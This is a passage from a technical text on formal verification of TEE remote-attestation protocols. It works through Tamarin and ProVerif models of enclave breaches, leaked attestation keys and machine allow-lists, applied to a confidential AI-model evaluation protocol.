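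However, the argument assumes that every session has fresh weights, whereas a developer will send the same weights again for each evaluation. Suppose the developer sends *w* to a sound machine on Monday and to a machine with a leaked key on Tuesday. The attacker learns *w* on Tuesday. For Monday's session, the lemma demands that Monday's machine had already lost its key, which it had not, so the lemma is false. The exception has to look at every session in which the developer sent these weights:

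```
lemma weights_reused:
  "All p w #i #j. DevSent(p,w)@i & K(w)@j ==>
     (Ex q #k #r. DevSent(q,w)@k & LeakAtt(q)@r & #r < #k)"
```

If the attacker knows the weights, then the developer sent them to a machine whose key had already leaked. Checking by hand shows that this holds. In practice, the weights are only as safe as the least secure machine the developer ever accepts.

ProVerif can express the same kind of ordering with time variables. This query corresponds to the version with fresh weights:

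```
query p: host, w: bitstring, i: time, r: time;
  event(devSent(p, w))@i && attacker(w)
    ==> event(leakAtt(p))@r && r < i.
```

Phases offer a coarser method. Everything in phase 0 happens before anything in phase 1, and when a new phase begins, ProVerif discards any process that has not reached it. To model a late theft, the modeller writes "phase 1" in front of the leak, and weight secrecy should then hold without an exception clause.

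Blanchet demonstrates this on a handshake between a client and a server. The secret from phase 0 stays safe if the server's signing key leaks in phase 1, but the attacker can read the recorded messages if the client's decryption key leaks. Blanchet also points out that this model leaves out sessions that are still running when the key leaks. It therefore misses a dangerous case in the worked protocol. If the key leaks after the parties have sent their nonces but before the developer has accepted any evidence, the attacker can still swap in forged evidence. The time-variable query covers this case because it allows the leak at any moment.

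### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

Both tools report success if the protocol is secure, but also if the modeller has accidentally excluded every run in which it could fail. Modellers can make this mistake in several ways when they write leak rules and exception clauses.

One mistake is to write an exception that is too broad, as in the any-leak lemma above. Tamarin Prover's secrecy template shows how easy this is to do. In the template, a participant who claims that a message is secret also records Honest(B) for each agent B it relies on, and the exception reads "some agent B had its key revealed, and the claimant relied on B". If the modeller forgets the second half, the lemma allows the secret to leak whenever any agent's key has been revealed, even if the claimant never relied on that agent.

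In a subtler case, the model records an ordinary power of the attacker as a compromise. The baseline attacker can run its own programs in genuine enclaves. If the rule for this records Compromised(*p*), a lemma that makes an exception for any compromised machine covers only attackers who never run an enclave.

To catch this, the modeller can narrow the exception and run the tool again. If the lemma still holds with "this machine" in place of "any machine", or with one of several alternatives deleted, the wider exception excluded cases that the protocol does protect. The modeller should keep narrowing the exception until the tool finds an attack. The attack trace then shows why the last part removed was necessary.

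A protocol that cannot finish causes a different kind of false success. Suppose the enclave hashes its public key followed by the two nonces, while the developer's rule expects the nonces first. No honest evidence ever passes the check. In a model without leaks, DevSent then never occurs, and every lemma that begins "if the developer sent the weights" is true, including the one with no exception. A lemma that some complete run exists exposes the mistake:

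```
lemma can_finish:
  exists-trace
  "Ex a b w t s #i #j.
     DevAccept(a,b,w,s)@i & EvalAccept(a,b,t,s)@j
     & not (Ex p #r. LeakAtt(p)@r)"
```

The last line is easy to leave out, but without it the check can pass even though no honest run can finish. An attacker with a leaked key can sign evidence in whatever order the developer expects, collect both parties' inputs, and sign a score that both accept. Tamarin would report that run as proof that the protocol can finish. If the model has other leak rules, the lemma must exclude them too. Tamarin Prover's tutorial takes the same precaution with its two-message protocol by requiring a client to finish without any leak of the server's key, and Tamarin finds such a run in five steps.

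ProVerif has no direct way to write "and no key leaked" in a query of this kind, but the modeller can get the same answer by asking for something that should be false:

```
query a: nonce, b: nonce, w: bitstring, t: bitstring,
      s: bitstring, p: host;
  event(devAccept(a,b,w,s)) && event(evalAccept(a,b,t,s))
    ==> event(leakAtt(p)).
```

This query is true only if both parties never accept a score before some key has leaked. In a working protocol they can accept one without a leak, so the verifier should return "false" with a trace of an honest run. A result of "cannot be proved" would not establish whether such a run is possible.

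The remaining trap concerns keys that an attacker could work out from the leaked one. In SGAxe, the sealing key opened the file that held the attestation key. A modeller who creates the two keys as independent random values, and who never models the file, can leak the sealing key and still prove that the attestation key is safe. The model has to contain the link:

```
rule Store_attestation_key:
  [ !AttKey(p, atk), !Chip(p, chip) ]
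  -->
  [ Out(senc(atk, kdf(chip, 'Intel'))) ]

rule Leak_sealing_key:
  [ !Chip(p, chip) ]
  --[ LeakSeal(p) ]->
  [ Out(kdf(chip, 'Intel')) ]

lemma sealing_leak_exposes_attestation_key:
  exists-trace
  "Ex p k #i #j. Made(p,k)@i & K(k)@j
     & not (Ex q #r. LeakAtt(q)@r)"
```

Here Make_machine must also create the chip's secret, from which kdf, a key derivation function, computes the sealing key. Because kdf is a public function, an attacker who obtained the chip's secret could compute every sealing key on that machine without any further rule. Tamarin uses the lemma to check whether the attacker can ever learn an attestation key without a direct leak of one. For a machine of this type, it should find a trace where this happens. If it finds none, the modeled attacker is too weak.

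One such check is worth writing for each step in a known attack. Some steps, such as reading the quoting enclave's memory through a processor flaw, have no counterpart in the algebra of keys and need their own leak rule or an extra output on an existing one.

### Comparing attackers by strength

When a model has several leak rules, each combination the modeller switches on defines a different attacker. Basin and Cremers (2009), in *From Dolev-Yao to Strong Adaptive Corruption*, made this systematic by writing each capability as a separate rule and combining the rules into a hierarchy of attackers. The hierarchy starts with the Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls only the network, and rises to attackers who can reveal parts of a participant's internal state during a run.

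They built these attackers into Scyther, an existing verifier named in their journal article *Know Your Enemy*, and used the extended tool to find new attacks on protocols. For example, it could check for key compromise impersonation, in which an attacker who has stolen Alice's key uses it to pose as somebody else when talking to Alice.

The ordering is useful because a new leak rule adds traces and removes none, so a property that holds against a strong attacker also holds, with the same wording, against every weaker one. The order is only partial, because neither a leaked channel key nor a leaked attestation key gives the attacker every capability the other does. A leaked channel key exposes a run that is already under way, while a leaked attestation key lets the attacker set up false runs on any computer.

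Consider weight secrecy, with no exception clause, against four compromises of the worked protocol: a leaked attestation key, a leaked channel key, a leaked sealing key and a rollback of stored files. They can occur in 16 combinations, but three verdicts settle all of them:

- The attestation key alone breaks weight secrecy, so all eight combinations that include it do too.
- The channel key alone also breaks it, which settles four more.
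- The sealing key and rollback together do not break it, because the only sealed file in the worked protocol is the run counter. The four combinations made from these two, including the empty one, are therefore safe.

The attestation key and the channel key are each a minimal breaking set, which is a set of compromises that breaks the property even though no proper subset does. The largest set under which the property still holds here is the sealing key with rollback. If the model included Intel's encrypted attestation-key file, as in the SGAxe rules above, the sealing key alone would also be a minimal breaking set.

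The boundary depends on both the property and the protocol. If two independent safeguards protect a property, the minimal breaking sets would be pairs of compromises. A designer would prefer this because an attacker would need both compromises at once.

Each new leak rule doubles the number of combinations, and leaks before and after the secret is sent count as separate rules. Ten rules give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to check by hand, but a script can generate the models and skip any combination whose result follows from an earlier one.

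Girol, Hirschi and colleagues automated this kind of search in *A Spectral Analysis of Noise* (2020). Noise is a framework for building a large family of key-exchange protocols, including ones used by WhatsApp, WireGuard and the Lightning payment network. For each protocol, the researchers computed the strongest threat model under which it remains secure, which let them compare the protocols by the threats each one withstands.

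The Noise specification also assigns security levels to its protocols. Girol and colleagues found that the specification omitted some assumptions and that, in some situations, a higher level gave strictly worse security. Jacomme and Kremer applied a similar approach to multi-factor authentication, using ProVerif to check protocols under combinations of threats such as malware and phishing.

A search can also start from the attacker's goal. In *Evaluating SGX's Remote Attestation Security Through the Analysis of Copland Phrases*, Veloz Baez (2022) described SGX attestation in Copland, a language for attestation protocols. A program called Chase then used this description to list scenarios in which the attacker corrupts some component and the party checking the evidence still accepts the evidence. Veloz Baez varied the assumptions to see which scenarios disappeared, and from this inferred which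 assumptions Intel had probably relied on.

Any of these searches may leave some combinations undecided because the tool fails to reach a verdict on them. A table that counted those combinations as safe would overstate the protocol's strength.

### Starting from distrust

Leak rules start with working hardware and add ways for it to fail. Guttman and Ramsdell's *Understanding Attestation* instead assumes that the attacker can obtain any long-term secret, and that hardware and software can misbehave in whatever way suits the attacker, except where an axiom rules it out. The axioms therefore list every trust assumption behind a successful proof.

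Their central assumption, written Non(K), is that nobody has compromised the key K. This means that only the intended owner has K, and that the owner uses it only as the protocol prescribes. When the owner is an enclave, someone has to check the second condition by reading or testing the enclave's code.

Guttman and Ramsdell use CPSA, a tool that takes a scenario, such as "a client has completed its run", and finds all the essentially different minimal executions that could explain it. For SGX, the scenario was a client that had sent evidence to Intel's attestation server under the older scheme and received a valid answer. CPSA works backwards from this scenario. The client could have received its nonce back only if the server had run, the server accepts only evidence signed with a genuine attestation key, and the quoting enclave signs only after checking a local report from the same processor.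 Each step relies on a trust assumption stated as an axiom.

On top of this, Guttman and Ramsdell placed a small protocol in which a client asks an enclave a yes-or-no question. The client encrypts the question together with two random values, and the enclave returns one value for yes or the other for no. The whole analysis needs five axioms. They then removed each in turn to see what CPSA could no longer conclude:

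| Axiom | Kind | Conclusion lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| A local report from a sound processor describes a real enclave | Hardware | An enclave with the reported code and key exists |
| Intel's server accepts only attestation keys that Intel issued and nobody has compromised | Trust | Anything beyond the server's own run |
| A processor with such a key protects its internal secret | Hardware, partly trust | The processor made a local report, and the enclave exists |
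| The reviewed program protects its private key | Attestation | The answer came from the enclave |
| The client checks evidence before it asks | Trust | Anyone other than the client took part |

The breaks from real machines each correspond to an axiom in this table. Foreshadow exposed attestation keys, which contradicts the axiom about Intel's server, and Guttman and Ramsdell acknowledge in a footnote that SGX therefore did not satisfy their axioms. DDRop contradicts the TDX equivalent of the first axiom, because the firmware reported an enclave that did not exist while the attestation key stayed secret. A leaked channel key contradicts the axiom about the reviewed program. The third column shows which conclusions no longer follow in each case.

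If the modeller forgets a leak rule, the protocol looks safer than it is, and nothing in the tool's output shows the omission. A missing axiom makes a proof fail, so the modeller notices and has to decide whether to add it. The danger with axioms is adding too many. Guttman and Ramsdell concede that nothing stops an analyst from writing "wishful-thinking rules", and they recommend reusing axioms that others have already examined. A longer version of their paper adds a layer to the analysis, in which an organisation uses Intel's confirmation once and then issues its own attestation keys. That layer requires four more axioms, two about how the organisation manages its keys and two about the enclave's code.

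Leak rules have the advantage of showing what an attacker would do. When an axiom is missing, CPSA can no longer justify a conclusion that depends on it, whereas Tamarin with a leak rule can produce the forged message. A modeller can use both leak rules and axioms. Guttman and Ramsdell note that Tamarin's restrictions, which make the tool ignore traces that violate a stated condition, can serve as axioms. The modeller could write the five axioms as restrictions, remove one, and read the resulting attack. A restriction that is too strong can rule out every complete run, so this approach also needs the can_finish check.

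### A published proof with an exception clause

*Confidential Serverless Computing* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact example of a conditional property for a real system. The system, Hacher, runs short-lived cloud functions inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. A small trusted program, the monitor, controls the functions. The company that supplies a function checks evidence from the monitor, then sends the monitor the function's private key. Users encrypt their requests with the matching public key, and each result comes with a report covering the software, input and output.

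They modelled this protocol in Tamarin with an unlimited number of machines, functions, suppliers and users. The secrecy lemma, rewritten in Tamarin's notation, is:

```
All s #i. Secret(s)@i ==>
  not (Ex #j. K(s)@j)
  | (Ex A #r. Compr(A)@r & KnowSecret(A,s)@i)
```

Under the lemma, a secret may leak only if the attacker has compromised an agent who had access to it. The strength of the lemma depends on who counts as having access, so Sabanic and colleagues listed the agents for each secret. The list for the function's private key contains the monitor and the supplier, and the list for the user's input also includes the user. They then tried to shorten the lists, and every reduction made the lemma fail.

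The supplier has to be on the list for the user's input because it holds the function's private key and could decrypt any request, even though the function runs on somebody else's protected machine. Users might not expect this dependency, and an exception for "any compromised agent" would have hidden it.

Sabanic and colleagues also tried the lemma with the added condition that the compromise came before the secret. Tamarin found an attack in which anyone who records the traffic and later obtains the function's private key can read all earlier requests. Sabanic and colleagues left this problem for future work. The worked protocol avoids it by creating a new channel key for each run.

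Their other main lemma is that when a user trusts a result, the expected function computed it from the expected input. The lemma has no exception clause, so it also covers runs in which the attacker has taken long-term keys. They added a check that a user can come to trust a result.

None of the clauses covers a hardware compromise. The model treats AMD's security processor as a black box that keeps its secrets and always reports correctly, and the threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels. A modeller could add hardware compromise with one more leak rule. The model represents evidence as a term gen(machine, measurement, data), so the rule would output such a term with a measurement and data that the attacker chooses. The supplier would then send the function's private key to a false monitor, and the secrecy lemma would fail until its exception clause also named the machine.

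## A breached enclave: reading its secrets or controlling its computation

An attacker can be "inside an enclave" in three senses. It can run its own program in an enclave that works correctly, read the memory of an enclave running somebody else's program (a read breach), or both read that memory and control what the program computes (a full breach). Each case needs its own rule in a model, but the first does not need a leak rule.

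### The attacker's own program

The baseline attacker can already obtain genuine evidence for any program except the trusted one. No hardware fails when it does, so the model grants the ability with an ordinary rule:

```
rule Attacker_program:
  [ !AttKey(p, atk), In(<m, d>) ]
  --[ OtherProgram(m) ]->
  [ Out(sign(<m, d>, atk)) ]

restriction never_the_trusted_one:
  "All m #i. OtherProgram(m)@i ==> not (m = 'eval')"
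```

Here 'eval' is the measurement of the worked protocol's program, and OtherProgram is there only so that the restriction can refer to it. Without that one-line restriction, this rule would be the False_evidence rule that represented DDRop, and it would model a hardware break instead of an everyday ability.

Jacomme, Kremer and Scerri (2017), in *Symbolic Models for Isolated Execution Environments*, built this ability into a process language. Every enclave process runs at a location, a label that stands for its program. When a process at location *l* calls report(*x*), it gets a term that binds *x* to *l* and that anyone can check. The attacker can forge such terms for every location except those the modeller marks as trusted. Using labels also means the tool doesn't have to treat programs as data.

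Tamarin now includes this language. In the syntax of Tamarin Prover's *Model Specification using Processes*, the first half of the worked protocol looks roughly like this:

```
predicates: Report(x, y) <=> not (y = 'eval')

let Enclave =
  ( in(x); let <a, b> = x in
    new ck;
    let ev = report(h(<pk(ck), a, b>)) in
    out(<pk(ck), a, b, ev>); ...
  )@'eval'

let Developer =
  new a; out(a);
  in(y); let <pkck, =a, b, ev> = y in
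  if h(<pkck, a, b>) = check_rep(ev, 'eval') then ...
```

The predicate lets the attacker make reports for any location other than 'eval'. Internally, the tool turns this into a rule much like Attacker_program.

One protocol that Jacomme and colleagues checked lets a user send inputs to a remote program, which returns each output with a report on all inputs and outputs so far. Tamarin proved in five seconds that an enclave produced whatever the user accepts. They then weakened the report. When it contained only a session identifier and the latest exchange, the attacker could make the user accept the second answer of a session without the first. When it contained only a sequence number, the attacker could join the first answer from one session to the second from another. Both attacks worked against uncompromised enclaves because the program had the hardware sign too little information.

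Harder protocols needed help from the modeller. Verifying a version that also keeps the inputs and outputs secret took nine seconds with four helper lemmas and about a day without them.

The language's reports contain no attestation key, certificate or machine, which limits how it can model compromise. A modeller can loosen the predicate, but that lets the attacker forge reports for every machine. An exception clause that names one machine needs explicit keys, as in the Tamarin rule above.

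### Copies of the trusted program

*πRA* (Lanckriet, Busi and Devriese) goes further and treats attestation as a cryptographic primitive, like encryption. A program can obtain an unforgeable token, called an attest, that depends on the hash of its code. Special send and receive commands use the attest to authenticate each message, and the model assumes that these commands prevent replays and impersonation.

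They used πRA to analyse MAGE, a method by which several SGX enclaves verify one another's identities. If program A contained B's hash and B contained A's, each hash would depend on itself. MAGE avoids this by first hashing every program without the others' hashes, then appending a table of these partial hashes to all the programs. A can then compute B's full hash from B's partial hash and the table, because SGX hashes a program piece by piece.

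Lanckriet and colleagues proved MAGE secure, but only under an attacker model that allows extra copies of the group's own programs, a caveat the original MAGE paper had not mentioned. In their example, a program answers 5 to the first question it receives and 6 to every later one. A client that asks two questions expects to get 5 at most once. But a malicious host can start another copy and send it the client's second question, which that copy also answers with 5. Both copies produce the same attestation, so the client cannot tell them apart. A session key solves the problem for one client, but several clients that depend on the same enclave have to coordinate, for instance through a group key exchange.

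The Attacker_program rule does not cover this attack, because it excludes 'eval'. A model of the worked protocol must separately let the host start any number of evaluation enclaves. The protocol withstands this attack. If the host shows one copy of the enclave to the developer and another to the evaluator, the developer and evaluator encrypt their inputs to different channel keys. Neither copy can decrypt both inputs, so neither produces a score.

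### Rules for reading and for control

Enclave models usually get secrecy and integrity from different assumptions. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains this for a Tamarin model of an enclave that plans the training of a shared machine-learning model across many users' devices. Secrecy comes from storing values in facts whose contents the attacker cannot see. Integrity comes from Tamarin's assumption that every participant follows its rules. A read breach removes only the secrecy assumption, while a full breach, in which the attacker also controls the enclave's computation, removes both.

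Suppose Ready(*p*, *ck*, *a*, *b*) represents an evaluation enclave that has sent its evidence and is waiting for inputs. The two breaches are then:

```
rule Read_breach:
  [ Ready(p, ck, a, b) ]
  --[ ReadBreach(p) ]->
  [ Ready(p, ck, a, b), Out(ck) ]

rule Full_breach:
  [ Ready(p, ck, a, b), !AttKey(p, atk), In(d) ]
  --[ FullBreach(p) ]->
  [ Ready(p, ck, a, b), Out(ck),
    Out(sign(<'eval', d>, atk)) ]
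```

Both rules put the Ready fact back, so the enclave continues as before. Full_breach also gives the attacker evidence for 'eval' with any data field it chooses, but doesn't reveal the attestation key. The processor measures a program when it loads, so the measurement stays the same after an attacker takes control, and the program can request evidence at any time.

A read rule can leak only what the model stores in a fact. If a single rule decrypts the inputs, computes the score and signs it, then *w* and *t* are never stored in a fact, although the real enclave holds them in memory. In the worked protocol, this omission does not weaken the attacker, because an attacker with *ck* can decrypt the ciphertexts it saw on the network. But the enclave also derives its sealing key during step 5, and the Read_breach rule does not leak that key. A modeller should list everything the real program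 holds in memory at each moment and leak all of it.

Recent proofs often assume that no full breach occurs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes an enclave that relays requests to AI companies' models. Its ProVerif model gives the host control of every channel, but its guarantee about where requests go depends on the enclave executing correctly. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for checking attestation evidence, assumes that nobody can make an enclave produce evidence that misrepresents its state. After a full breach, the evidence still correctly records what the machine loaded but no longer describes what is running.

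### The transparent enclave

In the transparent enclave model, an attacker can see everything in an enclave except the attestation key, but the enclave still computes correctly. Tramèr and colleagues proposed this model because they thought side channels might be unavoidable. They showed that such an enclave still supports useful protocols, including what they called a sealed-glass proof. This is a kind of zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

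*Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, by Pass, Shi and Tramèr, formalizes the model. It starts from an ideal processor with two operations. One installs a program, and the other runs it on an input and returns the output with a signature over the program and output. In the transparent version, the attacker also sees the program's internal state, but not the signing key.

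*AGATE* (Martinico and Kohlweiss) explains that leaking the program's random bits to the host is enough to reveal every intermediate value. The host already knows the program and supplies its inputs, so with the random bits it can repeat the whole computation.

The equivalence depends on when the leak starts. If it starts after step 2 of the worked protocol, the enclave has already generated *ck*, and later random bits reveal nothing about it. The weights would therefore be safe in a model that leaked only those bits, but a real attacker who reads memory would copy *ck*. Martinico and Kohlweiss mention a stronger leak that exposes the enclave's whole working memory, including secrets from before the attack, and the Read_breach rule uses this stronger leak.

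A transparent enclave can still make a commitment, which fixes a value and keeps it hidden until the committer opens it. The committer gives the value to an enclave on its own machine and later asks the enclave to sign it as the opening. The enclave leaks the value only to the committer, who already knows it. The committer cannot change the value because it cannot change the enclave's computation.

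The full protocol from Pass and colleagues is more complicated because their proof method requires a way to open a commitment to a different value. The receiver chooses a secret *x*, and its enclave attests to *c*, the result of applying a one-way function to *x*. The committer's enclave stores *c* and will sign a false opening for anyone who presents *x*. Only the receiver knows *x*, so the committer cannot use this backdoor.

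Zero-knowledge proofs work for the same reason. The prover runs a checking program in an enclave on its own machine, gives it the secret, and sends the verifier a signed "true". In the πRA version of this proof, Lanckriet and colleagues say that it does not matter who controls the enclave. With a transparent enclave it does matter, because a verifier that hosts the enclave can read the secret.

The general condition is that every secret in the enclave belongs to whoever hosts it. An evaluation between rivals cannot meet this condition, because the weights *w* and the tests *t* have different owners. If the developer hosts a transparent enclave, it learns the tests, and if the evaluator hosts it, the evaluator learns the weights. If the tests are public, the developer could host the enclave and prove its score without revealing the weights.

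### The worked protocol under a read breach

A read breach gives the attacker *ck*. It decrypts both ciphertexts from step 4, so weight secrecy and test secrecy fail.

Result integrity fails too, although nobody altered the computation, because the enclave signs the score with the same *ck*. The attacker can discard the real answer and sign *a*, *b* and a score of its choice, and the signature passes the check in step 6. The attacker can also send the developer a high score and the evaluator a low one, so agreement fails as well.

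The score must be carried in evidence to preserve integrity, as in the Cambridge design. The enclave requests evidence from the machine with the hash of *a*, *b* and *s* in its data field, and each party checks the evidence against measurement *m*. An attacker who can only read the evaluation enclave cannot sign evidence, and the genuine program requests evidence only for a score it has computed.

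This change needs a label inside the hash. In step 2, the program hashes pk(*ck*), *a* and *b*, and it accepts whatever nonces arrive from the network. Without a label, an attacker could defeat the evaluator's check even without a breach:

1. The attacker starts one copy of the program and gives it *b* and a false score as the two nonces. The copy returns evidence over its public key, *b* and the false score.
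2. The attacker starts another copy with that public key as the developer's nonce and *b* as the evaluator's. The evaluator finds its own nonce in the right place and sends its tests.
3. The attacker now presents the evidence from the first copy. The evaluator reads it as a score for this session and accepts.

In practice, different lengths for keys, nonces and scores might prevent the confusion. Putting the word "key" in one hash and "score" in the other prevents it whatever the lengths.

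The senders must also authenticate their inputs, as they do in step 4, with keys that a read breach does not expose. In the outsourced-computation protocol that Jacomme and colleagues verified, the user and the enclave protect their messages with a shared symmetric key. Anyone who read that key from the enclave's memory could submit inputs in the user's name. The developer and the evaluator in the worked protocol use signing keys that never enter the enclave, so an attacker who can read its memory cannot impersonate them.

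With both conditions in place, the following lemma should hold, in a model where no attestation key leaks. DevAccept now also records the machine named in the certificate:

```
lemma integrity_despite_reading:
  "All p a b w s #i. DevAccept(p,a,b,w,s)@i ==>
     (Ex x y #j. Scored(p,a,b,x,y,s)@j & #j < #i)
     | (Ex #r. FullBreach(p)@r & #r < #i)"
```

The exception clause leaves out ReadBreach, so the lemma covers runs in which the attacker reads the secrets of every evaluation enclave. Agreement also holds in these runs, because each party signs one ciphertext for its nonce, only the enclave that generated *ck* accepts both inputs, and that enclave produces one score.

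These properties can hold even when the evaluation is worthless. Suppose a dishonest developer reads *ck* before sending its weights. It waits for the evaluator's ciphertext, decrypts the tests, trains a model on the answers and submits that model. The enclave computes a correct score from the inputs that both parties signed, so no integrity property fails. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to its weights before the evaluator sends anything.

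Whether the run limit holds depends on what the attacker reads. If it copies the sealing key during step 5, it can rewrite the counter. But an attacker who already has *w* and *t* doesn't need to, because it can compute as many scores as it likes without the enclave.

### The worked protocol under a full breach

Moving the score into evidence does not help against a full breach. The attacker makes the breached program request evidence for a score that it never computed. The machine signs the evidence with a sound attestation key, the measurement is *m*, and both parties accept. The attacker can repeat this with a different score for each party. Signatures on the inputs don't help either, because the breached program can ignore the inputs.

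Tamarin may still report that the run limit holds, because Run(*p*) marks runs of the agreed program and the attacker's code does not record it. To expose the failure, the modeller must make the Full_breach rule record Run(*p*) each time it supplies evidence for a score. The same problem can affect any property that counts the actions of a participant the attacker has taken over.

| Property | Attacker's own program | Read breach, protocol as written | Read breach, score in labelled evidence | Full breach |
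|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight secrecy | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Test secrecy | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Result integrity | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Agreement | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Run limit | Holds | Fails if the attacker reads the sealing key | Fails if the attacker reads the sealing key | Fails |

### Whether real attacks stop at reading

The labelled evidence restores the two integrity verdicts only if an attacker who can read the evaluation enclave cannot also get the attestation key. That assumption is hard to defend on SGX, because Intel keeps the key in the quoting enclave, which, as Martinico and Kohlweiss note, has no special hardening beyond carefully written cryptographic code. A flaw that makes one enclave on such a chip transparent is likely to make the quoting enclave transparent too. Foreshadow and SGAxe both started by reading memory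 and went on to forge evidence.

Martinico (2025) ran into a similar gap between model and hardware with Steel, a protocol described in *Trusted Execution for Private and Secure Computation*. Steel's security proof is based on the ideal processor of Pass and colleagues, which does not account for rollback attacks, and these attacks make Steel insecure.

Some attacks, however, only read secrets. TDXRay can expose the secret words that an evaluation program looks up, but it extracts nothing from signing code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. On AMD machines, TEE.fail extracted individual signing keys from inside a virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's evidence.

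Dörre, Mechler and Müller-Quade proposed a model between these extremes, which Martinico and Kohlweiss summarise. If the manufacturer can protect the cryptographic code in the quoting enclave, it could offer the same code to every enclave. In the model's "almost-transparent" enclave, the attacker sees the results of symmetric encryption and key exchange but not the randomness behind them. If the model were extended to cover decryption and signing with *ck* and applied to the worked protocol, the attacker would still learn *w* and *t*, because they are the results of decryption. But *ck* would stay secret, and scores would remain genuine even in the protocol as written.

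They also define a "semi-honest" enclave, in which the manufacturer has a backdoor for recording what any enclave does, whoever hosts it, but chooses to do nothing more than read.

A modeller should therefore keep the read breach as a separate rule, but for SGX should also run it together with a leaked attestation key. Anyone who claims that integrity survives a read breach needs to explain what prevents the attacker from obtaining the attestation key on the hardware in question. The secrecy verdicts don't depend on that key, because an attacker who reads the evaluation enclave learns both the weights and the tests.

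## A leaked attestation key

An attacker who holds an attestation key can impersonate the evaluation enclave without breaching it. The Leak_attestation_key rule already models this ability by giving the attacker the key and recording LeakAtt(*p*). The damage depends on whose key leaked and which machines the two parties accept.

### Forging a whole evaluation

Suppose the attacker has extracted the key from a server it bought, and can intercept the parties' messages. It attacks a new session of the worked protocol like this:

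1. The developer and the evaluator send their nonces *a* and *b*. The attacker reads both and stops them from reaching any enclave.
2. On an ordinary computer, the attacker generates a key pair, *x* and pk(*x*). It signs evidence giving the measurement *m* and the hash of pk(*x*), *a* and *b*, and sends this with the certificate of the stolen key.
3. All three of each party's checks pass, because the certificate and the signature are genuine and the measurement and the hash are the expected ones.
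4. The developer encrypts *w* to pk(*x*), and the evaluator encrypts *t* to it. The attacker decrypts both and ignores the signatures.
5. The attacker invents a score *s*, signs *a*, *b* and *s* with *x*, and both parties accept it.

No enclave runs at any point. The attacker could have scrapped the server the day before. A modeller can ask Tamarin for a run of this kind, with both acceptance events now recording the machine named in the certificate:

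```
lemma score_without_any_run:
  exists-trace
  "Ex p a b w t s #i #j.
     DevAccept(p,a,b,w,s)@i & EvalAccept(p,a,b,t,s)@j
     & not (Ex q #k. Run(q)@k)"
```

With the leak rule in the model, Tamarin should find such a trace. Without it, there should be none.

In sessions that begin after the leak, weight secrecy and test secrecy fail at step 4. Result integrity and agreement also fail because both parties accept a score that the agreed program never computed, and the attacker can send each party a different score. Moving the score into labelled evidence preserved integrity under a read breach, but it does not help here because the attacker can sign that evidence too.

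The run limit still holds as written. It counts runs of the genuine program, and there are none. That verdict is worth little to a developer who has just accepted a hundred invented scores, so it makes sense to count acceptances as well:

```
lemma one_accepted_score_per_machine:
  "All p a b w s c d v u #i #j.
     DevAccept(p,a,b,w,s)@i & DevAccept(p,c,d,v,u)@j
       ==> #i = #j"
```

For an allowance of one run, this holds in the baseline because every accepted score needs a run on the machine named in the certificate. It fails after a leak because the attacker can present the same certificate any number of times.

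The attacker now has *w* and *t*, so if it also has a copy of the evaluation program, it can compute and return the true score instead of inventing one. Both parties then see a plausible number and have no reason to suspect a theft. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on cloud services, in which the attacker reads a client's request and passes it to the genuine service, so the client still gets the answer it expected. Result integrity fails in the model even when the score is right, because no enclave computed it.

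A dishonest party may care more about forging a score than learning the other side's secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a design for certifying properties of proprietary software without disclosing it, advises against letting developers host the auditing enclave, partly because a developer who extracted the key could issue its own certificates.

### The attacker chooses which key signs

An earlier lemma, weights_unless_this_machine_before, guaranteed that fresh weights stay secret unless *p*, the machine named in the certificate, had already lost its key. The lemma is provable, but a developer who accepts every genuine machine lets the attacker choose *p*. An attacker with a single leaked key will always present the matching certificate, so the exception will always apply.

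For planning purposes, the developer should therefore read the clause as "unless somebody holds the key of any certified machine that nobody has revoked".

A named list changes who chooses. Suppose the parties agree in advance which machines they will accept, and the developer's rule for step 4 also requires the fact OnList(*p*):

```
rule Approve_machine:
  [ !AttKey(p, atk) ]
  --[ Listed(p) ]->
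  [ !OnList(p) ]

lemma weights_named_list:
  "All p w #i #j. DevSent(p,w)@i & K(w)@j ==>
     (Ex q #l #k #r. Listed(q)@l & DevSent(q,w)@k
        & LeakAtt(q)@r & #l < #k & #r < #k)"
```

Reasoning by hand shows that the attacker can learn the weights only if the developer sent them to a listed machine whose key had already leaked. A key stolen from an unlisted machine is useless against this developer, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to its own chip and the attacker cannot alter the certificate. Each party has to check the list itself. If only the developer does, the attacker can still send forged evidence to the evaluator and obtain the tests.

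*TEE Anchor* turns the list into certificates. An organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor it operates, signs it, and publishes the result. A verifier checks the evidence as usual, then compares the identifier in it with the one the organisation signed. In tests on Intel machines at Google and Microsoft, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine or discovers a break, without waiting for the chip maker.

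There are several other ways to publish such a list. Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). AMD can give a registered cloud provider a signing key whose certificate identifies that provider. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public register of machines and their locations, and *TEE Anchor* criticises it for the effort of adding an entry, which can involve physical witnesses and requires a majority vote of the members.

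All of these depend on how a machine gets onto the list. Gu and colleagues similarly distinguish environments that satisfy the chip vendor's checks from those that a provider has also authorised, and say that whether authorisation really hinders an attacker depends on how the provider grants it. A rival could, for example, extract a server's key and then sell the server to the data centre. *TEE Anchor* leaves such supply-chain attacks to the organisation, which can guard against them by resetting a machine's attestation data when installing it.

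### Group signatures and what revocation can do

A named list requires evidence that identifies a machine, but Intel designed its older group-signature scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), to prevent such identification. Each machine in a group has its own private key, but Intel publishes a single public key that verifies signatures from all of them. Intel does not know the private keys, because each machine generates its own in a blinded exchange with Intel's servers.

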